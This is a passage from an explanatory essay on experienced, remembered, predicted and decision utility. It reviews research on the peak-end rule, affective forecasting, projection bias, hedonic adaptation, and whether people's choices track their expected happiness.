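A hospital could put this mistake to use. Colonoscopy can catch cancers early, but people who remember the test as horrible may not come back for the next one. *Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003) reports a randomized trial with 682 outpatients. For half of them, the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes after the examination before removing it. This was uncomfortable, but for many patients it hurt less than the minutes before. Staff opened the envelope with the patient's assignment only at the final stage of the procedure, so that they could not treat the groups differently before then. They did not tell patients which group they were in.

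| | Usual ending | Prolonged ending |
|---|---|---|
| Pain in the last three minutes (0 to 10) | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Overall discomfort, rated afterwards (0 to 10) | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Ranked it worst of eight unpleasant experiences | 14.0% | 8.3% |
| Returned for another colonoscopy | 48% | 53% |

The effect on memory was small but clear, and it was about the same after the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups. The effect on behavior is much less certain. Over a median follow-up of 5.3 years, the difference of five percentage points in return rates could easily have been due to chance. The effect became statistically significant (41 percent higher odds of returning, P = 0.038) only after the researchers adjusted for previous colonoscopies, the reason for the examination and what the doctor found.

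One reason for the adjustment is that, by chance, the group with the usual ending included more people who had already had a colonoscopy, and such people were more likely to return anyway. However, the researchers picked these three factors because the factors predicted return in the same data, and the confidence interval for the increase runs from 2 to 96 percent. It is reasonable to believe that the gentler ending brought some people back, but not to rely on it.

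The trial also provides evidence about the formula. Average pain throughout the procedure had a correlation of 0.56 with the later rating, compared with 0.44 for worst pain and 0.33 for final pain. Redelmeier and colleagues do not give a figure for worst and final pain combined. Duration again mattered little (0.10). Average pain was no higher or lower in longer procedures, so they generally involved more pain in total, but patients' memories hardly reflected it.

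### How the rule has fared since

Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, combined 174 estimates from this literature. The correlation between the peak-end measure and later judgments was 0.58 (95 percent confidence interval 0.49 to 0.66), and it held across the conditions they compared. It was stronger than the effect of how an episode began, of its least intense part, or of whether it was getting better or worse. Duration had essentially no effect. The average of the whole experience predicted later judgments about as well as the peak and the end did.

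This result favors the rule in that two moments do remarkably as well as the complete record, and they may be enough for someone who wants to predict a memory from little data. But the peak and end of an episode also tend to resemble the rest of it. A patient in severe pain at the worst moment has usually been in a good deal of pain at other times. To find out whether people give the peak and the end *extra* weight, researchers have to test whether these moments still help to predict the memory once the average is known.

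Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025), in *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, compared momentary and remembered happiness in everyday life. Over four weeks, 1,889 people in Germany and Poland reported several times a day how happy they felt, and at the end they answered questions about their happiness in retrospect. The average of each person's daily reports accounted for 45.7 percent of the differences in how happy people said they had been in general. Adding each person's happiest report and last report raised this to 48.1 percent, so the peak and the end carried a little extra weight.

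The wording of the question also mattered. When Scharbert and colleagues asked about the past four weeks, the last report had a small effect and the happiest report had no detectable effect. When they asked people to estimate their own average answer, neither report had a detectable effect. Only about 400 people answered each of these two questions, so the researchers could have missed very small effects. They also tried replacing single reports with the best and last days, and with the best and last weeks. Across all these combinations, 10 of 18 effects were statistically significant. People also remembered the month as happier, more anxious and more stressful than they had reported at the time, a difference that the peak-end rule doesn't cover.

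Earlier studies of everyday life had mixed results. Some found an effect of only the peak or only the end, and two found no effect of either after controlling for the average. Most had fewer than 80 participants. Holidays are an obvious test because they are long, varied and eagerly discussed afterwards. A 2013 study by Geng and colleagues found peak and end effects for holidays but did not control for the average. In 2008, Kemp, Burt and Furneaux followed students on vacation and found that the peak-end rule was not an especially good predictor of how happy the students later remembered being. The students' happiness during their most memorable or unusual day was a better predictor.

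Kahneman and colleagues, who proposed the rule, warned that the original experiments all used short episodes that were either pleasant or unpleasant throughout and in which people were passive. They also expected duration to count when people had a reason to think about it, as when an episode lasts much longer than expected. Redelmeier and colleagues give the wait for surgery as an example. Duration neglect has held up well in the most studied settings. The special role of the ending seems less robust, and some later experiments suggest that an ending does not get extra weight just for coming last.

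An experiment by Fredrickson, which she and Kahneman describe in their paper on the films, suggests that the last part of an experience may shape people's judgement partly because they believe it is the end, not only because it is recent. Pairs of strangers talked for three half-hour sessions and then gave their overall impression of the relationship. When people believed they had just had their last conversation, their impression closely matched how they had felt during it. Those who expected to meet again on another day showed no such match, although the conversation was just as recent for them.

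### The experiencing self and the remembering self

Kahneman came to describe the gap between experience and memory as a conflict between two selves. The experiencing self lives through each moment and could answer "Does it hurt now?" The remembering self looks back and answers "How was it, on the whole?" The two selves are names for two kinds of judgment that one person makes. These judgments conflict for most of the students in the cold-water experiment, and a doctor choosing a trial for one of them would have to decide which judgment to follow.

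Kahneman liked to tell the story of a man who listened with delight to a long recording of a symphony until a scratch on the disc made a dreadful noise near the end. The man said the noise had ruined the whole experience. Kahneman answered that the experience had been almost entirely good and that the noise had ruined only the memory of it. Scientific American's *Colonoscopies clarify inner workings of minds* quotes him calling this confusion of an experience with its memory "a compelling cognitive illusion."

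The best reason to distrust memories of an experience is that people distrust them too once they see what is left out. When asked directly, people agree that the duration of pain matters, so this standard is not imposed on them from outside. In unpublished experiments that Kahneman and colleagues mention, participants who compared the pain records of a long and a short trial side by side almost always chose the short one. They went wrong when they judged each record separately, as people normally judge their memories.

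There is also little reason to expect memory to be an accurate record of happiness. Rats that receive repeated electric shocks become more afraid if the shocks are stronger, but not if they last longer. An animal can learn what to avoid without remembering the total pain. Kahneman and colleagues suspect that neglecting duration does people more serious harm than a cold hand. An addict who remembers intense pleasures and mild miseries, and neglects how much longer the miseries lasted, may look back on the addiction without regret.

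On this view, memory is still useful evidence, and researchers can improve it by asking people separately how long an episode lasted and how it felt on average, then calculating the total themselves. The results of Scharbert and colleagues give this some support, since people's retrospective answers matched their reports made at the time most closely when the question asked for an average.

But people also live with their memories afterwards. Total utility can include this, since it counts the slide shows after a safari as further episodes. The same reasoning could justify the prolonged colonoscopy. Suppose the procedure takes three more minutes at a pain level of 2, which adds 6 units. If the better memory then spares the patient ten minutes of dread at level 1 before the next appointment, the patient suffers 4 fewer units overall. Someone who cares only about experience can accept this,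 because good memories count only for how it feels to have them, not as a measure of how good the earlier experience was.

A more ambitious defense holds that people who look back are often judging what an experience came to, rather than trying to add up their feelings. A woman who spends a happy year expecting a promotion and then sees it go to someone else may call the year wasted, even if she is right about how it felt. Kahneman and colleagues similarly note that people may not count the pleasure of hoping when the episode ends in disappointment. The strangers in Fredrickson's experiment may also have been judging this way when they gave a last conversation more weight than one among many. *Extracting meaning from past affective experiences* (Fredrickson, 2002) calls the evidence for the peak-end rule "robust, but qualified," and proposes that researchers should assess what particular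 moments mean to the people who remember them.

This defense seems right about careers, friendships and perhaps holidays. It does not work for the cold water, where nothing was at stake and the students who chose the longer trial could not say what they had gained. It also has a problem that total utility avoids, because people can revise their memories, while the total for a recorded episode is the same whenever someone computes it. The woman may feel differently about her year if the job turns out to be miserable, so anyone who wants to go by her verdict has to specify when she gives it.

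### Kahneman's change of mind

Kahneman had done more than anyone to bring the experiencing self back into economics, but he grew less sure that its experiences alone should define welfare. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), he asks readers whether they would still go on a holiday, and to the same place, if they knew that at the end all their pictures would be destroyed and a potion would erase every memory of it. When he discussed this with people, most seemed to think that losing the memories would make the holiday worth much less, and some said they would not bother to go.

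He then asks about a painful operation. The patient will be awake and will scream and beg the surgeon to stop, but will afterwards take a drug that removes all memory of it. Kahneman found people surprisingly untroubled by the prospect. When he imagined himself as the patient, he felt about as much pity as he would for a stranger. He concluded that he identified with his remembering self, which seemed odd to him because the experiencing self does all the living.

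These were informal conversations, and Kahneman did not present them as data. He gave more weight to research on people's goals. Students who had said at about eighteen that being well off was essential to them were, some twenty years later, much more satisfied with their lives if they had a high income. Income made far less difference to those who had not cared about money. How people judged their lives depended on what they had set out to do, which a record of their moods would not show. Kahneman wrote that he no longer thought a definition of well-being could ignore what people want, but he also rejected one based only on how they feel when they think about their lives. He settled for a hybrid that takes both selves into account. In interviews in 2018 he went further, saying that people do not seem to want to be happy in the sense he had studied, and that they want to be satisfied with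 themselves and their lives.

This may well describe what people want correctly, but that doesn't settle whether the standard should change, and his example of the operation can also be used to argue against changing it. The patient on the table is in the same position as the man with amnesia and two toasters, except that the pain is far worse. If pain that nobody will remember doesn't count, then the left-hand toaster does its owner no harm, and a hospital could save money by replacing anesthetics with the amnesia drug. Hardly anyone would accept that for a patient who is screaming now. The people whose indifference Kahneman noticed were imagining the operation beforehand or thinking of it as already over.

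A hybrid view accommodates both reactions, but it needs a way to weigh them when they conflict. Kahneman did not offer a formula for this. Even in the cold-water trials, which are about as simple as such a conflict can be, the answer depends on how much half a minute of pain should count against a slightly better memory.

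## Predicted utility: how people forecast what they will enjoy

Someone choosing between two new jobs has no memories of either, so she has to predict how each would feel. Psychologists call this affective forecasting. The argument that people's choices contain all the information about their enjoyment depends on people predicting these feelings accurately.

According to the Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting*, people predict very accurately whether an event will feel good or bad. For example, hardly anyone expects to enjoy gallbladder surgery more than a weekend in Paris. People make more mistakes about how strong a feeling will be, how long it will last, and how much of their lives it will affect.

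### How long a setback hurts

The impact bias is the tendency to overestimate how strongly, or for how long, an event will affect one's feelings. The best-known evidence comes from a study of decisions about tenure, a permanent university post. Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998), in *Immune Neglect*, surveyed current and former assistant professors at the University of Texas at Austin. The 33 current ones predicted how happy they would be, on a scale from 1 to 7, at various times after getting tenure or failing to get it. The 67 former ones, who had received their tenure decisions within the past ten years, reported how happy they were when surveyed.

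| | Predicted happiness | Reported happiness |
|---|---|---|
| Got tenure, first five years | 5.90 | 5.24 |
| Failed to get tenure, first five years | 3.42 | 4.71 |
| Got tenure, years six to ten | 5.65 | 5.82 |
| Failed to get tenure, years six to ten | 4.97 | 5.23 |

The current professors expected the decision to make a difference of about 2.5 points during the first five years, but the reported difference was about 0.5. Their forecasts for the later years were accurate, so they knew they would eventually get over a failure but expected it to take longer than it does.

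Gilbert and his co-authors acknowledge two weaknesses in the table. Only seven of the former professors had failed to get tenure in the past five years, which is too few to show that failing makes no difference. Those who dreaded failure most may also have worked hardest to avoid it, so the people who failed may have cared less to begin with.

To rule out self-selection of this kind, the researchers followed the same people before and after an event they couldn't control. They questioned 57 voters leaving a polling station in the 1994 election for governor of Texas and reached 25 of them a month later. Supporters of the losing candidate, Ann Richards, had predicted that their happiness would be 4.07 if she lost. It was 5.33, about the same as before the election.

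People overestimated their reactions to bad events much more consistently than their reactions to good ones. Students who had never been through a breakup predicted that their happiness would be 3.89 two months after one, whereas students who had recently had one reported 5.42. But single students predicted almost exactly how happy people in relationships were.

### Coming to terms with events

Gilbert and colleagues think the difference arises because people work to reduce bad feelings but don't work in the same way to increase good ones. After a rejection, they find reasons to discount the judge or decide that they never much wanted the prize. The researchers call these defenses the psychological immune system and the failure to allow for them immune neglect. Richards's supporters rated George W. Bush 2.93 out of 7 as a future governor and expected to think no better of him if he won. A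 month after he won, they rated him 3.60, although he had not yet taken office.

But people may also predict worse reactions to losses because losses feel larger than gains. To test immune neglect more directly, Gilbert and his co-authors varied how easily people could explain away a rejection. They had 91 female students apply for a $25 job by answering questions into a microphone. Some believed one business student would decide, based on questions with little relevance to the job. Others believed three business students would judge their answers to relevant questions and reject an applicant only if all three independently found her unfit. Every applicant received a rejection letter.

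Applicants in both groups predicted that ten minutes after a rejection they would be about two points less happy, on a ten-point scale, than when they arrived. The two groups felt much the same right after reading the letter. Ten minutes later, those the panel rejected were 1.26 points less happy than when they arrived, while those the single student rejected had returned to their initial level of happiness. The applicants had not foreseen that a bad judge's decision would be easier to dismiss.

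This is modest evidence, because each group had only about 20 forecasters. The difference at ten minutes was statistically significant, but the test of the whole pattern, which compared forecasts with experiences at both times, was not (P = 0.18). Two other experiments gave similar results, but the groups reporting their actual feelings were also small. The evidence that people overestimate how long they will be unhappy is stronger than the evidence that immune neglect is the reason.

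People have these defenses all their lives, yet they don't seem to learn to expect them. Gilbert and his co-authors suggest that this ignorance may be useful. A student who expects failure to be miserable has a reason to skip a party and study. A job applicant who rehearses how easily she could do without it would forecast her feelings more accurately, but she may stop wanting the job and try less hard to get it.

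### Life in California

People can also mispredict how they will feel because they think about only part of what their lives will contain. Wilson and Gilbert (2005) call this focalism and give the example of football fans who imagine how they will feel after a big win but forget that they will also have deadlines at work. In the closely related focusing illusion, people judging a whole, such as life in another region, give too much weight to the part they are attending to.

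In *Does Living in California Make People Happy?*, Schkade and Kahneman (1998) tested this with 1,993 students at two universities in the Midwest and two in Southern California. Some rated their satisfaction with their own lives on a scale from −5 to +5. Others rated how satisfied a student with their values and interests would be at one of the other universities.

After adjustment for demographic differences, the Californians were only 0.01 points more satisfied with their own lives than the Midwesterners were. But Midwesterners predicted that a student like them would be 0.57 points more satisfied in California than elsewhere in the Midwest, and Californians predicted a difference of 0.64 points.

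The students were right that Californians were more satisfied with their winters. The actual gap was about four points, and Midwesterners predicted 4.4. But the students overestimated how much winter mattered to satisfaction with life as a whole. They also rated climate as more important for someone in the other region than for someone in their own.

The students were predicting for somebody similar, not for themselves after a move. Another problem is that Schkade and Kahneman judge the predictions against people's ratings of their own lives. They suggest that people don't think about the climate when they give these ratings, even after a mild reminder. If so, a student in Michigan might be cold and miserable on many winter mornings and still rate her life just as highly. The study shows that people mispredict how satisfied others say they are, but it doesn't show that weather has no effect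 on total utility.

People are subject to the same illusion when they rate their own lives. Schkade and Kahneman cite a study in which students reported how happy they were and how many dates they had had in the past month. The answers correlated only 0.12 when the happiness question came first, but 0.66 when the dating question came first. Someone who has just thought about dating can overrate its importance to her current life.

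People seem to predict what a life is like more accurately when they know more about it. Schkade and Kahneman asked 119 students how often people with paraplegia are in good and bad moods. Students who had never known anyone with paraplegia estimated that these people were in a bad mood 43 percent of the time and a good mood 32 percent. Students with a paraplegic friend or relative estimated 20 percent for bad moods and 53 percent for good.

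### Hungry today, hungry next week

Hungry people tend to buy too much food, because it is hard to imagine not wanting it. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, treat this as one case of a general error. People understand the direction in which their tastes will change, but underestimate how far. The three economists call this projection bias and write it as

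predicted u(c, s) = (1 − a) × u(c, s) + a × u(c, s′)

Here c is what the person will consume, s is the state she will be in when she consumes it, and s′ is the state she is in now. The number a runs from 0 to 1. If a is 0, she predicts her future enjoyment correctly. If a is 1, she assumes that her future tastes will be the same as her present ones.

Suppose a chocolate bar is worth 10 to a woman when she is hungry and 2 when she is full, and a is 0.5. If she is hungry now and will receive the bar after lunch next week, when she will be full, she predicts 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 6. She knows she will want it less than she does now, but she still expects three times the enjoyment she will get.

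Projection bias changes her choice only when the value of the alternative lies between the bar's true value and her forecast of it. If she could have an apple worth 4 to her after lunch, she will choose the bar, because she forecasts its value as 6, and give up two units of enjoyment. If the apple is worth 1 or 7, she will choose correctly despite the error.

In an experiment described by Loewenstein and colleagues, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) asked office workers to choose a snack to receive a week later. The choices included fruit, chocolate bars and crisps. Some workers chose late in the afternoon, when they were likely to be hungry, and others just after lunch. The researchers also varied whether the snack would arrive late in the afternoon or just after lunch. The table shows how many workers chose an unhealthy snack.

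| | Will be hungry when it arrives | Will be full when it arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry when choosing | 78% | 42% |
| Full when choosing | 56% | 26% |

The workers took their future hunger into account, since more of them chose an unhealthy snack for the late afternoon than for after lunch. But their present hunger also affected their choices, although it would have passed by the time the snack arrived. Loewenstein and his co-authors assume that workers showed their true preferences when they would be as hungry at delivery as they were when choosing. The shares of these workers choosing an unhealthy snack differ by 52 percentage points (78 − 26). By comparison, the share was 16 points too high among hungry workers choosing for after lunch, and 22 points too low among full workers choosing for the late afternoon. If percentages of people could stand in for utilities, a would be about 0.3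 (16/52) in the first case and 0.4 (22/52) in the second.

The 42 percent is a rough estimate, and it doesn't show that each worker was partly biased. The same figure could equally come from a group in which three in ten hungry workers chose as though they were about to eat and the rest forecast perfectly.

Projection bias is a particular problem for things that people buy once and keep. Suppose a tent is worth 10 a day to a man in good weather and 2 in bad weather, and good and bad days are equally common. Its average worth is 6 a day, so he shouldn't pay more than the equivalent of that. If his estimate falls halfway between this average and what the tent is worth to him today (a = 0.5), he values it at 8 when it is sunny and 4 when it rains. At a price of 7, he will wrongly buy it the first time he passes the shop on a sunny day. At a price of 5, he will wrongly refuse it on a rainy day,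 but he can come back when the weather improves. People can correct a mistaken refusal later but usually can't undo a mistaken purchase, so those with many chances to buy will on average buy too much.

In *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders*, Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang (2007) looked for this bias in a company's records. If cold weather makes people overvalue warm clothing, they should be more likely to return warm clothing they order on cold days. The researchers estimated that the probability of a return was about 4 percent higher when the temperature on the day of the order was 30°F lower. The effect is small, but these customers were spending their own money. Returns may understate the error, because some people keep coats they regret buying.

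The same formula applies to tastes that change slowly. Loewenstein and his co-authors give the example of a stressed undergraduate who starts smoking and plans to quit when she graduates. She underestimates how much she will want cigarettes once she is addicted, so she doesn't quit as planned. People who get used to a higher standard of living may likewise save less than they intended, because they didn't foresee how much they would come to need the extra spending.

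### How far people adapt

Hedonic adaptation is the fading of an emotional response to a lasting change in circumstances. The error in a gloomy forecast depends on how much people adapt. Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman made adaptation famous with *Lottery Winners and Accident Victims* (1978). They interviewed 22 winners of large lottery prizes, 29 people paralyzed in accidents, and a comparison group of 22. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness at 4.00, the comparison group at 3.82 and the accident victims at 2.96.

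Schkade and Kahneman say the study found only small differences in happiness. This is a fair description of the winners, but the accident victims were almost a point less happy than the comparison group. The study became famous partly because the victims were still happier than most people would guess. But the researchers interviewed each person only once, so they could not measure how much anyone's happiness had changed.

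Panel studies survey the same people year after year, so researchers can compare a person's answers before and after an event. *Unemployment Alters the Set Point for Life Satisfaction* (Lucas, Clark and colleagues, 2004) used 15 years of answers from more than 24,000 people in Germany. Satisfaction fell sharply when people lost their jobs. It then rose again, but on average it did not fully recover, even after they had found new work. People who had been unemployed before reacted just as badly the next time.

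The evidence on disability counts more strongly against the idea that people adapt to everything. In *Long-Term Disability Is Associated With Lasting Changes in Subjective Well-Being*, Lucas (2007) followed people in Germany and Britain for several years before and after they became disabled. Their satisfaction fell by 0.4 to 1.3 standard deviations, and he found little recovery. In *Does Happiness Adapt?*, Oswald and Powdthavee (2008) found more recovery in Britain, estimating that people regained 30 to 50 percent of the loss, depending on the severity of the disability. On either estimate, someone who expects a serious disability to make her less satisfied for years is probably right, though she may still exaggerate by how much.

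Lottery winners don't seem to return entirely to their original level of well-being either. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020), in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, surveyed Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after the draw. Winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives than comparable players, and the difference didn't shrink over time. The effects on happiness and mental health were significantly smaller. Money may improve how people judge their lives more than how they feel from day to day, so how much they seem to adapt depends partly on which one a researcher measures.

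In *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility in public policy*, Loewenstein and Ubel (2008) conclude that people don't adapt fully or to everything, but that they adapt enough that most circumstances affect well-being less than factors such as genetic inheritance do. They add that people with kidney failure or paraplegia report moods fairly close to those of healthy people, and much better than healthy people would expect. According to Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, people expect to get used to noise, but if anything it annoys them more over time. This is the only case the three researchers know of in which people may get even the direction of the change wrong.

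### The dispute over the impact bias

In most studies of the impact bias, researchers ask people to imagine an event and predict how happy they will be "in general" afterwards. After the event, the researchers ask how happy people are in general, without mentioning the event. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, argue that this makes forecasts look worse than they are. Someone who has just imagined losing an election may think the researcher wants to know how she will feel *about losing*, in which case the researcher is comparing answers to two different questions.

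They tested this with 394 students who had a preferred candidate in the 2008 American presidential election. Before the vote, half predicted how happy they would feel in general if Barack Obama won, and the other half predicted how happy they would feel about his winning. The wording made no difference. Obama's supporters predicted about 7.5 out of 9, and supporters of his opponent, John McCain, predicted about 3.

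The wording of the question after the election made a large difference to how accurate the forecasts appeared. Students who were asked how happy they were in general reported less extreme feelings than they had predicted, whichever candidate they supported. Among those asked how they felt about the result, McCain's supporters had predicted their feelings accurately and Obama's were slightly happier than they had expected. Forecasts correlated 0.89 with feelings about the result, but only 0.30 with general happiness.

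In a second study, Levine and colleagues asked students how they had understood the question about happiness in general. Three quarters thought it asked how they would feel when the election came to mind, and a quarter thought it asked how they would feel for most of the day. The students who had misread it predicted a happiness of 7.7 after a victory, and those who had read it correctly predicted 7.0. In a third study, students predicted their happiness in general after a disappointing exam grade. The average prediction rose from 4.3 to 5.1 when they first answered a separate question about the grade, which made clear that the two questions were different.

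Misunderstanding the question therefore explains part of the impact bias. It doesn't explain Gilbert and his co-authors' finding, in their election study, that voters changed their minds about Bush, or the applicants' failure to see that it would matter who rejected them.

Wilson and Gilbert replied in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013). They objected mainly to the review of earlier studies in the paper by Levine and her co-authors. They argued that the review left out many studies that contradicted its conclusion, misclassified others, and combined experimental conditions that were meant to have opposite effects.

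Some of these decisions changed the results substantially. For studies in which people reported their feelings about an event immediately after it, the original review had found no overestimation (an effect of −0.01 standard deviations). Wilson and Gilbert's recoding gave 0.50, or 0.35 without the most disputed studies. The original team rejected the recoding in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* (Levine, Lench and colleagues, 2013). They also argued that the main pattern held even with the recoding, because the overestimation was still largest when people reported their general happiness after a delay.

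The two sides also disagreed about what counts as a delay. In one of Gilbert's 1998 experiments, students read a newspaper story about a baby who suffocated when a playpen collapsed. After answering two questions about how well written and interesting the story was, they reported their feelings. They were much less upset than other students had predicted from a summary of the story. Wilson and Gilbert believed the readers must still have been thinking about the baby. Levine and colleagues thought the two questions could have distracted them, and ran a similar experiment to test this.

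| | How bad people felt (9-point scale) |
|---|---|
| Predicted from a summary | 4.92 |
| Reported immediately after reading | 4.33 |
| Reported after two questions about the writing | 3.41 |
| Reported after a neutral two-minute video | 2.93 |

The experiment reproduced Gilbert's result when there was a short interruption, but found no statistically significant overestimation without one. Levine and her co-authors take this as evidence that people can predict how an event will feel while they are thinking about it. That seems right, though two minutes of video removed a surprising amount of the feeling. In preliminary work summarized on Grantome, a database of research grants, Lench and Levine again found that people predicted the intensity of their feelings much better than their frequency or duration.

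Total utility depends on duration as well as intensity. Suppose a voter correctly predicts that she will feel four points worse whenever she thinks about a lost election, and she thinks about it for half an hour of a sixteen-hour day. Her average for the day falls by 4 × 0.5 / 16, or about 0.13 points. If she expects to feel four points worse all day, she overestimates the loss by a factor of 32, entirely because she misjudges how long the feeling will last.

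### Which errors change choices

An exaggerated forecast doesn't always lead to a bad choice. Suppose one job would add 4 units to a woman's enjoyment and another would add 2. If she doubles both, she expects 8 and 4 and still takes the better job. But suppose the first job also requires a move that would reduce her enjoyment by 3 units, and she predicts this loss correctly. The first job would then add only 1 unit overall, but she expects 5 and still chooses it over the second. Exaggeration can therefore lead to a bad choice when people exaggerate a benefit more than the loss that comes with it, but not when they exaggerate every outcome by the same proportion. Wilson and Gilbert make a similar point about people who overestimate how much they will enjoy a new car and might be better off spending the money on something else.

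Immune neglect should make people too cautious, because it leads them to overestimate the impact of bad outcomes more than good ones. An even chance of gaining 3 units of utility or losing 2 is worth taking, but someone who expects the loss to feel like 4 will turn it down. Similarly, people might stay in unhappy relationships because they expect a breakup to hurt for longer than it would. Immune neglect could also lead people to choose the wrong risk, if they don't see that they would recover from one kind of failure more easily than from another.

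The focusing illusion matters most when two options differ in one obvious way. A student who moves to California expecting a happier life may pay for the move and get only better weather. If better weather was all she wanted, she made no mistake. An error that comes only from misreading a researcher's question should have no effect outside the study.

The claim that forecasting errors change what people do is mostly inferred, because the studies of tenure, elections and California recorded forecasts and feelings but not choices. The most direct evidence comes from studies of projection bias, in which office workers picked different snacks and customers sent back clothes they had ordered in the cold.

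## Decision utility: what choices express besides expected enjoyment

If a customer returns a coat she ordered on a cold day, we can see that she made a mistake, but most choices leave no such sign. If a woman takes a demanding job and then enjoys her life less, she may have misjudged how the job would feel, or she may have known and taken it anyway because it supports her parents or she thinks the work matters. An economist who sees only her decision and her mood can't tell which. He needs to know what she expected when she decided, and whether she would make the same choice if she knew exactly how the job would feel.

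### Choosing against one's own forecast

In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) described pairs of options to people and asked which they would choose and which they thought would make them happier. A person answers both questions with the same beliefs, so a wrong forecast alone can't make the answers differ.

The 2,699 respondents were 1,066 patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, 1,000 American adults interviewed by telephone, and 633 students at Cornell University. The researchers wrote 13 scenarios. In one scenario, one job pays $80,000 and allows 7.5 hours of sleep a night, and the other pays $140,000 but allows six hours.

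On average, the two answers agreed 83 percent of the time. The table shows how often students chose against their own forecasts in five of the scenarios, excluding students who expected to be equally happy either way.

| Choice | Chose the option they expected to be less happy with | Most common reversal |
|---|---|---|
| An apple or an orange | 5% | No clear pattern |
| Visiting family or saving the airfare | 17% | Saving the airfare (12%) |
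| More sleep or more pay | 24% | More pay (23%) |
| A sociable college or a selective one | 25% | The selective college (22%) |
| Following a passion or a practical career | 38% | The practical career (35%) |

The researchers included the choice of fruit to check their method, since little besides enjoyment should affect it. They based the scenarios about family, college and career on decisions students had named as important in their own lives. In all seven scenarios that set money against something else, more people chose the money than expected to be happier with it.

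Careless answers don't explain the pattern well. If people had been more careless about one of the two questions, its answers would have been closer to an even split in every scenario. In Denver, the choices were closer to even in three scenarios, and the forecasts were closer in two others. But asking the same person both questions may have exaggerated the differences between choices and forecasts. On average, the share of people choosing an option differed from the share expecting to be happier with it by 10.8 percentage points when the same people answered both questions, and by 7.4 points when different people answered each.

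The researchers also had the students compare the options on eleven other aspects of life, such as health, social status and their family's happiness. Within scenarios, predicted happiness alone accounted for 38 percent of the variation in choices, the other eleven aspects alone for 21 percent, and all twelve together for 41 percent. Each extra point of predicted happiness on a seven-point scale went with a 0.46-point increase, on a six-point scale, in how strongly students favored an option. The next largest increases were 0.12 points for a sense of purpose, 0.08 each for control over one's life and the family's happiness, and 0.06 for social status.

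Happiness was therefore by far the best single predictor, but its lead was smaller in the choice between a passion and a practical career. In that choice, the figure was 0.27 for the student's own happiness, 0.21 for the family's happiness, 0.17 for purpose and 0.16 for status. Benjamin and colleagues suggest that weights like these could go into an index of well-being.

These results fit the view that people have aims besides their own happiness. The psychologist Christopher Hsee, who had found similar reversals earlier, thought people were mistakenly giving too much weight to things they can count, such as a salary, and too little to how they will feel. A preference for the better-paid job fits either explanation. But Hsee's account doesn't explain why a sense of purpose, which is hard to count, mattered more than anything except happiness.

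When the researchers also asked the students directly, only 7 percent said that any reversals they had made were mistakes, although 23 percent thought they would regret them. The 7 percent is probably too low, because people tend to defend answers they have just given. The researchers also asked which option respondents would *want* themselves to choose. In 28 percent of cases, this differed from the option they said they would choose, so a choice can depart from a person's considered aims as well as from her expected happiness. The findings about purpose, family and the other factors held when the researchers excluded these cases.

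The rate of agreement also depends on the options offered. Someone who cares about status as well as happiness will still choose the happier option when the difference in status is small. Some of the Denver patients chose between a well-paid career and one that would leave a lasting legacy, at three different levels of pay. Among those whose answers changed consistently with pay, an average of 12 percent chose against their forecast at each level, but 22 percent did so at one or more levels.

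### Hours of work

In *Back to Bentham, Should We?*, Akay, Bargain and Jara (2017) compared two estimates of how much people value income and free time, one based on their actual work choices and the other on their reported satisfaction. They used 5,501 yearly records of single people in a British household survey from 1996 to 2005.

Their first estimate came from working hours. If a woman could earn another £60 a week by working ten more hours and doesn't, the free time seems to be worth more to her than the money. Tax and benefit reforms helped with this estimate because they changed what people gained from extra work for reasons outside those people's control. The second estimate came from how satisfied people said they were with their income and their leisure, weighted by how closely each was related to their overall life satisfaction.

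On average, the two estimates were very similar. *Experienced versus decision utility*, the version published in the *Scandinavian Journal of Economics* in 2023, compares each person's actual hours with the hours that would maximize their satisfaction. About three quarters of people made choices that were "not inconsistent" with maximizing it. Constraints could explain more than half of the deviations. If a man wants to work 30 hours a week but his employer offers only 40, his hours don't reveal his preference, and he isn't making a mistake or pursuing some further aim by working them.

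Men, Londoners and more educated people worked as though leisure mattered less to them than their reported satisfaction implied. They may work too much, or they may want something from work that the satisfaction questions don't cover. The researchers estimated each person's best hours from people with similar characteristics, so a woman who loves her job more than others like her will appear to be overworking.

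The agreement also concerns satisfaction, which probably matches choice more closely than total utility does. People tend to be satisfied when they get what they aimed for, even if their daily experience is unpleasant. The Denver patients' choices conflicted with their predicted life satisfaction in 11 percent of cases and with their predicted happiness in 17 percent.

### How strong is the evidence for a gap?

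Mitrouchev argues that we lack significant evidence that decision utility and experienced utility diverge, and that economists may have to return to decision utility as their criterion of welfare. He relies on the study by Akay and colleagues and on Carter and McBride's *Experienced Utility versus Decision Utility* (2013). Carter and McBride started from prospect theory, an influential account of how people choose under risk. It holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each further dollar gained or lost matters less than the last, which gives an S-shaped curve. Reported satisfaction followed a similar curve when the reference point was what people had expected or what others received, but not always when it was their own past outcomes.

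Decision utility and experienced utility can follow curves of the same shape and still rank options differently. Suppose a man's choices and his enjoyment both follow S-shaped curves for pay and for free time, but pay has twice as much weight in his choices as in his enjoyment. He will sometimes take the job he would enjoy less.

Mitrouchev's better argument is that researchers who claim people chose badly need to know what those people would have chosen if they had been able to maximize their enjoyment. Researchers usually don't know this. The objection is fair to most claims about jobs and careers, but it has little force against the cold-water experiment, in which the students had tried both options and the longer one only added pain. Kahneman and colleagues describe such choices as a preference for dominated options. Mitrouchev replies that people's memories may be what matters. But that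 is an argument about which standard to use, and in making it Mitrouchev concedes that choice and experience diverged. The forecasting errors that Kahneman and Sugden (2005) blame for anomalies in people's preferences are further evidence of a gap between the two.

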